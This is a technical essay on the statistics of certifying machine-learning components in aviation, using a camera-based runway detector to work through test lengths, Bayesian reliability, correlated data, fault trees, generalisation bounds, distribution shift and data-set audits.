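Fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for very long tests. In *reliability growth modelling*, engineers fix each fault as it appears and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. The program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. The last faults take so long to find because they rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

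Computers have become much faster since then, and a developer can replay recorded images far faster than real time. Butler and Finelli also considered accelerated testing, which helps with systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their target. Accelerated testing helps less with a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second. For a runway detector, faster computers shorten the processing, but somebody still has to fly or simulate new approaches and establish the correct answer for each one.

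Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian analyst treats the failure rate as an unknown quantity, describes beliefs about it before the test by a probability distribution called the *prior*, and updates the prior with the test results. If the analyst begins with no view about the rate, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

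t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the analyst must already have observed 10⁹ failure-free hours.

A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The analyst can reach that conclusion only by starting with a probability of nearly 50% (the two priors they try give 46% and just under 50%), so the test hardly changes the estimate.

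A good record with earlier products gives some support for such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the analyst had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful avionics projects out of ten give a respectable 92%, but this assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others, and a company's first neural network doesn't much resemble its hand-written software.

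### What prior evidence adds

The same group at City University in London later looked for conclusions that hold without a full prior, which experts can rarely justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, then calculates the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask the assessor for a single number, the probability P that the software has no dangerous faults. The worst prior turns out to be simple. It puts probability P on a failure probability of zero and the remaining 1 − P on a single value q. After s demands without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

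[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(s+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^s].

The calculation then uses the q that makes this probability as small as possible. If q were large, a few tests without a failure would rule out faults, and the prediction would be optimistic. If q were tiny, even faulty software would hardly ever fail. The worst q is in between, where faults can plausibly stay hidden during the test and cause failures afterwards.

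With P = 0.5, a year of clean operation gives at least an 83% chance of another clean year with the same amount of use. With P = 0.9, the chance is at least 97%. This minimum falls over longer periods. For P = 0.5 and a future period ten times as long as the past one, it is about 60%, and it approaches P as the future period grows.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) applies this to airliners. A successful type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification provide perhaps 1,000. That is too few to predict the whole lifetime, but the authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues contend that this is the first scientific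 explanation of why software certification in aviation works as it does. Their paper is a proposal, and they had not yet asked certifiers what values of P they would accept.

The argument depends on P, which is zero for a runway detector with known misses. An assessor can state a weaker belief instead, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some very strict design target. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a worst-case formula for this situation. If the design target is much stricter than the rate b that the applicant has to show, it leads to the following figures for 95% confidence:

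| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed | For b = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9/b | 29 million |
| 75% | 1.8/b | 18 million |
| 90% | 0.75/b | 7.5 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost as much testing as the zero-failure rule requires. Starting 90% sure cuts the testing by a factor of four, which is useful but far short of the factor of thousands needed for the strict rates. An assessor who starts 95% sure is satisfied before testing begins. For a neural network, the difficult step is justifying the starting confidence in the first column, because there is no long record of similar products and, for camera networks, little prospect of a proof.

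More cautious assumptions about the failure probability can require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started from the common assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. Under this uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands without failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the totals rise to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one.

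Their 2026 paper warns against recording only that a classifier failed, without noting whether it missed something or raised a false alarm. In one scenario, software fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure concludes that roughly 10¹⁰ further successes would restore confidence. An assessor who distinguishes the two types, and makes the same kind of worst-case calculation, concludes that about 10¹³ are needed. Anyone testing a runway detector should therefore record whether it missed a runway or reported one that wasn't there.

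### One approach, 1,800 images

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but developers usually count each image as a trial. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 1,800 of them in a three-minute approach. They show the same runway in the same light and haze, and any dirt on the lens appears in all of them. If the detector finds the runway in one image, it will very probably find it in the next one, a tenth of a second later, so the second success adds almost no new evidence.

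Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose the data consist of groups of m images, one group per approach, and any two results from the same approach have correlation ρ. The variance of the measured error rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent images, so

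effective sample size = number of images / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Take 20 approaches, which give 36,000 images. The table shows what they are worth.

| Correlation ρ within an approach | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,900 |
| 0.1 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | about 40 |
| 0.9 | about 22 |

Even a correlation ρ of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by 95%. A faster camera doesn't help, because one approach never counts as more than 1/ρ independent observations.

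If the detector makes no error in the 36,000 images, a tester who treats the images as independent will claim an error probability below one in 12,000. A tester who counts each of the 20 approaches as one observation can claim only that fewer than about 14% of approaches go wrong. (For such small samples the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n.) If the crew flew all 20 approaches on four clear mornings, there are only four observations for a fault that depends on the day's weather, and four results without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of more than 50%.

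A test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, the correlation between failures. Until flight data show how long errors persist, the safe choice is to count each approach, or even each day, as one independent trial, rather than each image. Generalisation bounds, the theorems that relate error on new data to error on the sample, usually assume independent examples too, so counting each image separately makes them look stronger than they are.

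Conservative Bayesian inference can include doubt about whether tests are independent, as Salako and Zhao (2022) showed in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In the 2026 analysis by Salako and Muhammad, an assessor with some doubt about independence gains confidence from clean results at first, but after enough of them the worst-case confidence falls again, eventually to zero. One would expect a very long clean run from excellent software, but also from mediocre software that has stayed in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the same effect. For the runway detector, another thousand approaches in sunshine would add little, and an applicant would do better to vary the airports, seasons and times of day.

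### From errors per frame to failures per hour

Machine learning engineers report errors per image, but a safety assessment needs failures per flight hour. Butler and Finelli give the basic conversion. If a system handles K inputs an hour and each fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Ktp.

At ten inputs a second, a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The runway detector works only during approaches. With one three-minute approach every two flight hours, it handles 900 images per flight hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would allow about one error in nine billion images, which is far below the error rate of any camera network.

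One bad image does not necessarily make the system fail. A *tracking filter*, a conventional program that combines successive positions, usually sits between the network and the display or autopilot and can bridge a brief gap. Cima and colleagues count integration with such a filter among the main topics of their safety assessment. Suppose the network gets 1% of images wrong and the system fails only when ten images in a row are wrong, which is a gap of one second. The failure rate then depends almost entirely on how the errors cluster.

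| How the wrong images occur | Approaches with a failure | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| In bursts of ten on average | about half | 0.25 |
| Only in 1% of approaches, throughout each | 1% | 0.005 |

The rates count at most one failure per approach. Three networks with identical scores per image differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ in the failure rate that matters. The figure in the first row is unusable unless the errors have been shown to be independent, and errors in consecutive video images practically never are. The simplest remedy is to count failures per approach from the start, with the filter running. The detector's 1,800 chances to err then count as one trial, and the test needs as much data as the zero-failure rule requires, which is 15 million approaches for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

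Salako and Muhammad make a similar distinction for self-driving cars, counting each decision a safety monitor makes rather than each camera or sensor reading. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a calibrated way to convert an error probability per decision into a risk per hour.

### Sharing the target among several components

Engineers usually reply to these numbers that the neural network doesn't have to meet the target alone. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants that barred safety cases from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Separate protection systems had to provide any further reliability required.

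A learned component is commonly paired with a *monitor*, which checks the network's output, and a *fallback*, which takes over if the monitor rejects that output. For the runway detector, the monitor could be a second camera with its own network, and the fallback could be to abandon the landing and climb away on conventional instruments. Cima and colleagues likewise assign separate assurance levels to the network and the other components.

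A *fault tree* shows how component failures combine to cause the event being assessed, here the aircraft following a false runway position or mishandling the climb-out. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together, and adds the probabilities of paths that can each cause the event alone. Suppose that on each approach the detector is dangerously wrong with probability 10⁻³, the monitor misses an error with probability 10⁻⁴ and rejects a correct output with probability 10⁻³, and the fallback fails when needed with probability 10⁻⁵.

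| Path to the event | Calculation | Probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong, monitor overlooks it | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detector wrong, monitor objects, fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Detector right, false alarm, fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

With one approach every two hours, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which meets the limit for a hazardous condition. The tests also seem practical. Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 approaches without a failure support the detector's failure rate. For the monitor, engineers can insert 30,000 false runway positions into ordinary recordings and check that it catches them all. The fallback is conventional equipment with a service record. Testing the whole system directly would take 15 million approaches.

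This saving depends entirely on the detector and monitor failing independently. Suppose fog covers both cameras on one approach in 10,000, and in this fog the detector is dangerously wrong half the time and the monitor misses half of those errors. Fog then adds only 5 × 10⁻⁵ to each component's average, so both can still match the overall figures used in the fault tree. But the probability that both fail together in fog is 10⁻⁴ × ½ × ½, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, which is 250 times the figure in the first line of the table. This equals 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is too high even for a major condition. A third camera would not remove this risk, because the fog would cover it too.

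The fault tree should use the probability that the monitor overlooks an error *given that the detector has just made one*. Planting errors in ordinary recordings doesn't measure this, because most of the recordings come from easy conditions. Measuring it directly would require 30,000 genuine detector errors. At one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting them would take 30 million approaches, twice as many as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli proved that, for systems in which several programs vote, the result depends directly on the probability of joint failure unless the analyst assumes independence, and that measuring this probability takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. In their example, two programs each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together only once in 10¹⁰ hours. A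 hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and so would appear to confirm the incorrect figure of once in 10¹⁰ hours.

A monitor that doesn't rely on a camera removes fog as a common cause of failure. It could, for instance, compare the detected runway with a stored map and the aircraft's satellite position. The detector and monitor can still share other causes of failure, such as an outdated map that the designers of both used.

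### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s several industries used *N-version programming*, in which different teams write programs for the same task and a voter takes the majority answer, on the assumption that separate teams would make separate mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long.

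Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

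Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed on the same input, and in two of those cases eight did. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 joint failures, a tenth as many. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

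About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault they examined affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees, and neither mistake was caused by the specification.

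The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications and that N-version programming can still be worthwhile. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude from the evidence that diversity makes a system more reliable, but by much less than independence would imply.

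They also explain why careful separation of the teams can't solve the problem. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and for cameras a foggy dawn is much harder than a clear noon. Two neural networks are, if anything, more likely to fail together than two programs written by different people, because their developers may well have trained them on the same images, which lack the same conditions.

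There is one case in which multiplication is legitimate. Strigini and Povyakalo refer to work by Littlewood and Rushby on pairs of different components, one of which may be perfect. Suppose the monitor is a short hand-written program that engineers can analyse completely. Whether it contains a fault was settled before take-off and doesn't depend on which image arrives. The system can fail only if the network is wrong and the monitor is imperfect, so, for given values of these two probabilities,

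P(system fails) ≤ P(network wrong) × P(monitor imperfect).

This multiplication is still valid in fog, provided that a "perfect" monitor is one that also works in fog. If the network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 1,000, and assessors are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵ per approach, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour before adding failures of the fallback. That meets the limit for a major failure condition but is 50 times the limit for a hazardous one.

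## Statistical theory: what a test result is worth when conditions change

The zero-failure rule applies only to a detector that makes no errors in testing. A real runway detector does make some, so its developer has a measured error rate and needs to know how far the true rate could lie above it. A *generalisation bound* is a theorem that limits this difference. It has the form

true error ≤ error on the sample + margin,

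and it holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The "true error" is the average over the whole distribution from which the sample came. The size of the margin depends mainly on whether the developer used the sample to choose the model.

### One fixed model and a held-out test set

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, covers the simplest case. The developer freezes the detector and only then draws n independent test cases. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives, with 95% confidence,

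true error ≤ measured error + √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ measured error + 1.22/√n.

| Independent test cases | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 15 billion | 0.001 percentage points (10⁻⁵) |

As with the zero-failure rule, n should count approaches, not images. Hoeffding's inequality requires 15 billion cases for a margin of 10⁻⁵, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 300,000 to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵. The inequality requires so many because it covers every error rate, including those near 50%, where chance affects the result most. Statisticians have tighter formulas for rare errors.

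The inequality doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it holds for a model with ten weights or a billion, as long as the test cases played no part in choosing the model. If the developer uses the test set to pick the best of K candidates, ln 20 becomes ln(20K). With 50 candidates and 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points.

### Why complexity bounds fail for large networks

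Training also picks the best of many candidates, but there are far more than 50. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With 60,000 training images, the same formula gives a margin of 1,360 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but contains no information, which theorists call *vacuous*.

A more refined way to measure the choice available to the training procedure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given design can label in every possible way, if one is free to set the weights. Cima and colleagues give the resulting margin as

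√( [d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n ),

where d is the VC dimension, n the number of training examples and 1 − δ the confidence. For networks of ReLU units, d can grow roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers.

This is still far too large. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained small networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The best known upper limits on the networks' VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a model with a VC dimension of only 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵ training examples for a margin of 10⁻⁵. A camera taking ten images a second would take three million years to record them.

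One of Dziugaite and Roy's experiments shows why a better formula of the same type wouldn't help. They trained a network with one layer of 600 hidden units to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It made errors on 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images. When they trained the same design on random labels, it made errors on only 0.7% of the training images but 50.8% of the test images, no better than chance. A margin that depends only on the design and the number of images is the same in both cases, so it has to be at least 50 points.

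Real tasks can need far fewer training examples than this worst case. LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, has an error rate below 1% after training on 60,000 images, although *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) estimates that VC theory would require millions or billions. A bound made for a narrower purpose can also require fewer samples. In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), a bound for networks that return a set of possible answers needed about 100 times fewer samples than a VC bound at an error level of 1%.

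### What PAC-Bayes and compression bounds achieve

Newer bounds take account of the weights that training actually found. In the *PAC-Bayes* approach, the analyst chooses a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training, the analyst chooses another distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, present, the margin for error rates is

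√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If a network still works well with random noise added to its weights, the analyst can choose a broad Q, which keeps the divergence small.

Dziugaite and Roy used this method on their digit networks and searched for the noise that gave the lowest bound. They obtained bounds of 16% to 22%, the first informative ones they knew of for modern networks with more weights than training examples. Using held-out images gave a bound of about 3%. Their guarantee applies to a *stochastic* network, which draws new random weights for every image. To use this guarantee directly, an avionics supplier would have to install such a network and give up the determinism that van Dijk's argument starts from.

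*Compression bounds* again count the possible networks, since a fixed code can describe only 2ᵏ of them in k bits. If a network fits into 10,000 bits and its training set has a million independent images, the margin is 5.9 points. The guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. That is less of a problem in avionics, where engineers often round or remove weights anyway so that a network can run on the aircraft's computer. Cima and colleagues point out that the simpler network may need less data for the same guarantee.

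Researchers disagree about how much these bounds explain. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) found that the value of a leading compression bound came mainly from the errors introduced by rounding the weights, and much less from the term for the network's complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that the compressed models are often useful in practice and that recent informative bounds for language models with billions of weights don't rely on this kind of compression.

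Other researchers have tried to certify the original network. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) divide the space of inputs into regions and use the number of training examples in each. For a large image classifier with a 20% error rate on ImageNet, they obtain an error bound of 30%. But Bazinet and colleagues class bounds of this kind as vacuous. They bound the error of a simpler substitute network, then add a limit on how often it disagrees with the original. Measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled images, which would suit a company with plenty of flight footage but few people to mark runway corners.

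*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on the digits for convolutional networks with measured error rates of 0.8% to 1.0%. The last column of the table gives the bounds from Hoeffding's inequality for the same measured errors, using the 10,000 test digits and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Source | Newer bound | Measured error | Hoeffding bound |
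|---|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan | 30% | 20% | 20.5% |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization* | 8.8–9.4% | 0.8–1.0% | 2.0–2.2% |

An ordinary test set therefore gives a better guarantee than the most advanced theory. The theoretical bounds can reuse training data, but an applicant for certification needs a separate test set anyway.

### How EASA and Daedalean use the bounds

EASA asks for such bounds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes an objective from the agency's guidance: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalization bounds." A second objective requires the applicant to check them on the test set. EASA also acknowledges that theoretical bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. The paper proposes to avoid this problem by running the network on every point of a grid of inputs and storing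 corrections in a table. That is possible for a network with a handful of inputs, but not for one that takes camera images.

The first EASA–Daedalean report surveyed the available bounds and made them part of the W-shaped process. According to the second report, by Cima and colleagues, the developer's estimate of performance on new data may come from complexity theory, testing or both. The report also uses the bounds to avoid having to prove that a network behaves identically after conversion for the aircraft's computer, which is hard. Because the bounds usually don't depend on how the developer arrived at the model, the developer can measure the error again on that computer and derive a new bound for the converted network. The main drawback is that the computer may be slow at processing a large data set.

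In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) go further and propose using the bound to calculate hazard rates, much as engineers use hardware failure rates. If the result is too high, the developer adds training data, especially unusual cases, and tries again. Kaindl and Kramer recognise that adding hand-picked cases changes the distribution of the training data, so the theorem may no longer apply.

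Every bound described so far assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Cima and colleagues apply this condition to both the development data and the images that arrive in service, which must come from the same operational distribution. They also warn that the bounds limit only an average, which can hide poor performance in part of the operating range. A developer who tested on 15 billion independent approaches, all on summer mornings in Switzerland, would know the error rate to within 10⁻⁵ for those conditions, but the bound would not apply to others.

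### How conditions can change

A distribution shift can affect the runway detector in three main ways:

- The frequencies of the inputs change, but the correct answer for each image stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The airline might start flying to a foggier airport.
- The correct answer for the same image changes, which is *concept shift*. An airport might close a runway without marking it yet, so that "runway" becomes the wrong answer although the picture looks the same.
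- Inputs arrive that the test distribution did not contain at all. If nobody collected images of snow, the first snowy approach is an out-of-distribution input.

A change in how often each condition occurs can be enough to invalidate a test result. Suppose the detector is wrong on 10% of approaches in fog and 0.01% in clear air. If fog makes up 0.1% of the test approaches but 2% of those in service, the overall error rate rises from about 0.02% in testing to about 0.21% in service.

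| Condition | Error rate | Share of tests | Contribution | Share of service | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 0.1% | 0.010% | 2% | 0.200% |
| Clear air | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.010% | 98% | 0.010% |
| Overall | | | 0.020% | | 0.210% |

The same model's error rate is more than ten times as high in service as in testing. Fog accounts for half the errors in testing and about 95% of them in service.

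### The total variation bound

How much worse could a shift make things in general? Let P be the test distribution and Q the operational distribution. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = maximum over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If F is again the set of inputs on which the frozen model fails, its error rate is P(F) in testing and Q(F) in service. Since F is one of the sets in the definition,

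Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The error rate of a frozen model can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance. (To include concept shift, P and Q must describe pairs of images and correct answers, and F becomes the set of pairs that the model gets wrong.) In the fog example, if only the share of fog changes, the distance is 2% − 0.1%, or 1.9 points. The error rate actually rises by only 0.19 points, because the detector still handles 90% of foggy approaches correctly. It would rise by the full 1.9 points if the detector failed on every approach in fog and none in clear air.

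An applicant could show that a shift adds no more than 10⁻⁵ to the error rate by showing that the distance between the two distributions is below 10⁻⁵. This is not feasible for images, because two collections of photographs almost never contain the same image, so a direct comparison would give the maximum distance of 1 even if both came from the same distribution. Engineers have to compare a few features instead, such as brightness, contrast, altitude and time of day.

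Comparing features can reveal a shift but can't rule one out. Cima and colleagues explain that if the features have different distributions, so do the images, but the image distributions can differ even when the feature distributions match. For example, two collections that agree in brightness and time of day may still differ in the tyre marks on the runways. Good tools for such comparisons are also scarce. In slides about its research project on approving machine learning applications, EASA mentions a "notable lack of tools" for checking completeness and representativeness.

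Measuring even one feature would take too much data. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate, to within 10⁻⁵, the share of landings in service that take place after noon. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18 billion independent landings. With one approach every two flight hours, the fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's calculation would need about 120,000 years to make them. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 approaches in service without an error would be enough to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵ without measuring the distance.

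### The Ben-David bound

The total variation distance is pessimistic because it considers every possible set of failures, including sets that no network of the given design would produce. A well-known bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues considers only differences that such networks can detect:

error in service ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ.

Two networks of the same design but different weights can disagree about an image. The term ½d is the largest difference, across all such pairs, between how often the two disagree on test images and how often they disagree on images from service. It is never more than the total variation distance. Engineers can in principle estimate it from unlabelled flight recordings, because disagreement doesn't depend on the correct answers, but the estimate has its own margin of error. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*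 (2021), which builds on the bound, notes that a neural network's VC dimension is usually larger than the number of samples, which makes the result difficult to interpret.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error rate and in-service error rate that any single network of this design could achieve. Calculating it requires the correct answers for images from service. A developer who had those answers could measure the detector's in-service error rate directly and wouldn't need the bound.

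The closed runway shows why λ can't be left out. Suppose its images make up 1% of the data both before and after the closure, and nothing else changes. The images are the same, so d is zero. But the correct answer changes from "runway" to "no runway", so every network gets each of these images wrong either before or after the closure, and λ is at least 1%. Unlabelled recordings would not reveal the problem. Researchers often assume that λ is small, which may be reasonable when the aim is to improve a model. In a safety case with a limit of 10⁻⁵, the applicant would have to justify that assumption to the same precision.

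### Reweighting by condition

If the developer knows what has changed, there is a more useful method than a worst-case bound. *Reweighting* takes the error rate measured in each condition and combines these rates in the proportions expected in service:

error in service = sum over conditions of (share in service × error rate in that condition).

This calculation gives the 0.21% in the last column of the fog table. We get the same result if we count each foggy test approach 20 times, because fog is 20 times as common in service as in the tests, and each clear approach 0.98 times.

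It is therefore enough for a test set to cover every condition and for the developer to know how often each occurs in service. The test set doesn't have to be representative, contrary to what van Dijk's fourth step suggests, and a representative one can be a poor choice. Among 10,000 test approaches with 0.1% fog, only ten are in fog. If the detector fails on one of them, the measured error rate in fog is 10%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 39%, which would mean an overall error rate of about 0.8% in service from fog. With 1,000 foggy approaches and 100 failures, the upper limit in fog falls to about 12%, and the limit for service to about 0.24%. The developer should collect more of the difficult conditions than their natural share and correct for it afterwards. This also deals with Kaindl and Kramer's difficulty for the test set, provided the developer records the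 condition each case belongs to.

The share of each condition in service has to come from other sources, such as weather records and flight schedules, and errors in those shares carry over to the result. Each additional percentage point of fog adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Reweighting can't supply an error rate for a condition that is missing from the tests, because there are no results to reweight. If the tests contain no snow, the developer can only assume the worst, that the detector always fails in snow. If snow makes up 0.1% of approaches in service, the overall error rate could then be as high as 0.31% instead of 0.21%. This method can support a limit of 10⁻⁵ only if all the untested conditions together account for fewer than one approach in 100,000, and nobody can estimate how often an unforeseen condition will occur. This is a strong reason for van Dijk's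 additional requirement that the system recognise unfamiliar inputs and reject them.

The method also assumes that images within a category have the same distribution in testing and in service. The fog category may not meet this assumption. Suppose that 80% of the foggy test approaches had light fog, in which the detector fails 2% of the time, and 20% had dense fog, in which it fails 42% of the time. The average failure rate in fog is then 10%, as in the table. If half the foggy approaches in service have dense fog, that average rises to 22% and the overall error rate to 0.45%. The developer would then have underestimated the overall error rate by more than half, despite using the right share of foggy approaches.

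Splitting fog into light and dense solves this problem, but conditions also interact. Cima and colleagues mention a machine learning folk tale about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day instead. Its training data may have contained enough tanks and enough variety in the light, but not in the right combinations. Similarly, a runway data set may include plenty of wet runways and plenty of night landings but no wet runways at night. Ten conditions with five levels each have almost ten million combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in every combination, with 300 error-free approaches each, would take about three billion approaches. Developers therefore have to merge most of these combinations into broader categories, and each merger can again put easy and difficult images under the same label.

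## Data audits: measuring whether a data set covers the operating conditions

Reweighting only works for conditions that the developer has named and counted. Someone therefore has to count the test approaches that show fog, a wet surface or a low sun, and identify which combinations are missing. An audit starts from the operational design domain (ODD), which may be only a few sentences long, and turns it into a list of parameters with limits, so that a program can check every image against the list.

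### Turning a description into parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters of an aviation ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, such as temperature, rain and brightness. Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude and pitch. System health parameters state whether the component must also work with a worn or failed part, such as a scratched camera lens. For each parameter, engineers give the permitted range and, where it matters, how often each value occurs.

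Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, did this for a camera-based landing system. They used LARD, a public data set of landing approaches that they had built from synthetic views and some real landing videos. Six parameters describe where the aircraft is and how it is oriented:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
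| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The list also has to record which parameters depend on each other. For example, if an engineer added height to these six, its value would follow from the distance and the vertical angle. An aircraft three nautical miles out on a 3-degree path is about 290 metres up. Treating height as independent would create many combinations that no aircraft can fly. Weather parameters depend on each other more loosely; snow, for instance, hardly ever falls at 20 °C.

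Cappi and colleagues also limited the domain to runways with the usual threshold stripes, fully visible in the image. They then limited it to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which generated their images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They have since added a flight simulator that can vary the weather and light. Narrowing the domain to fit the data is legitimate if the aircraft switches the system off in rain and at night. A narrower domain improves the audit result, but pilots can use the system on fewer approaches.

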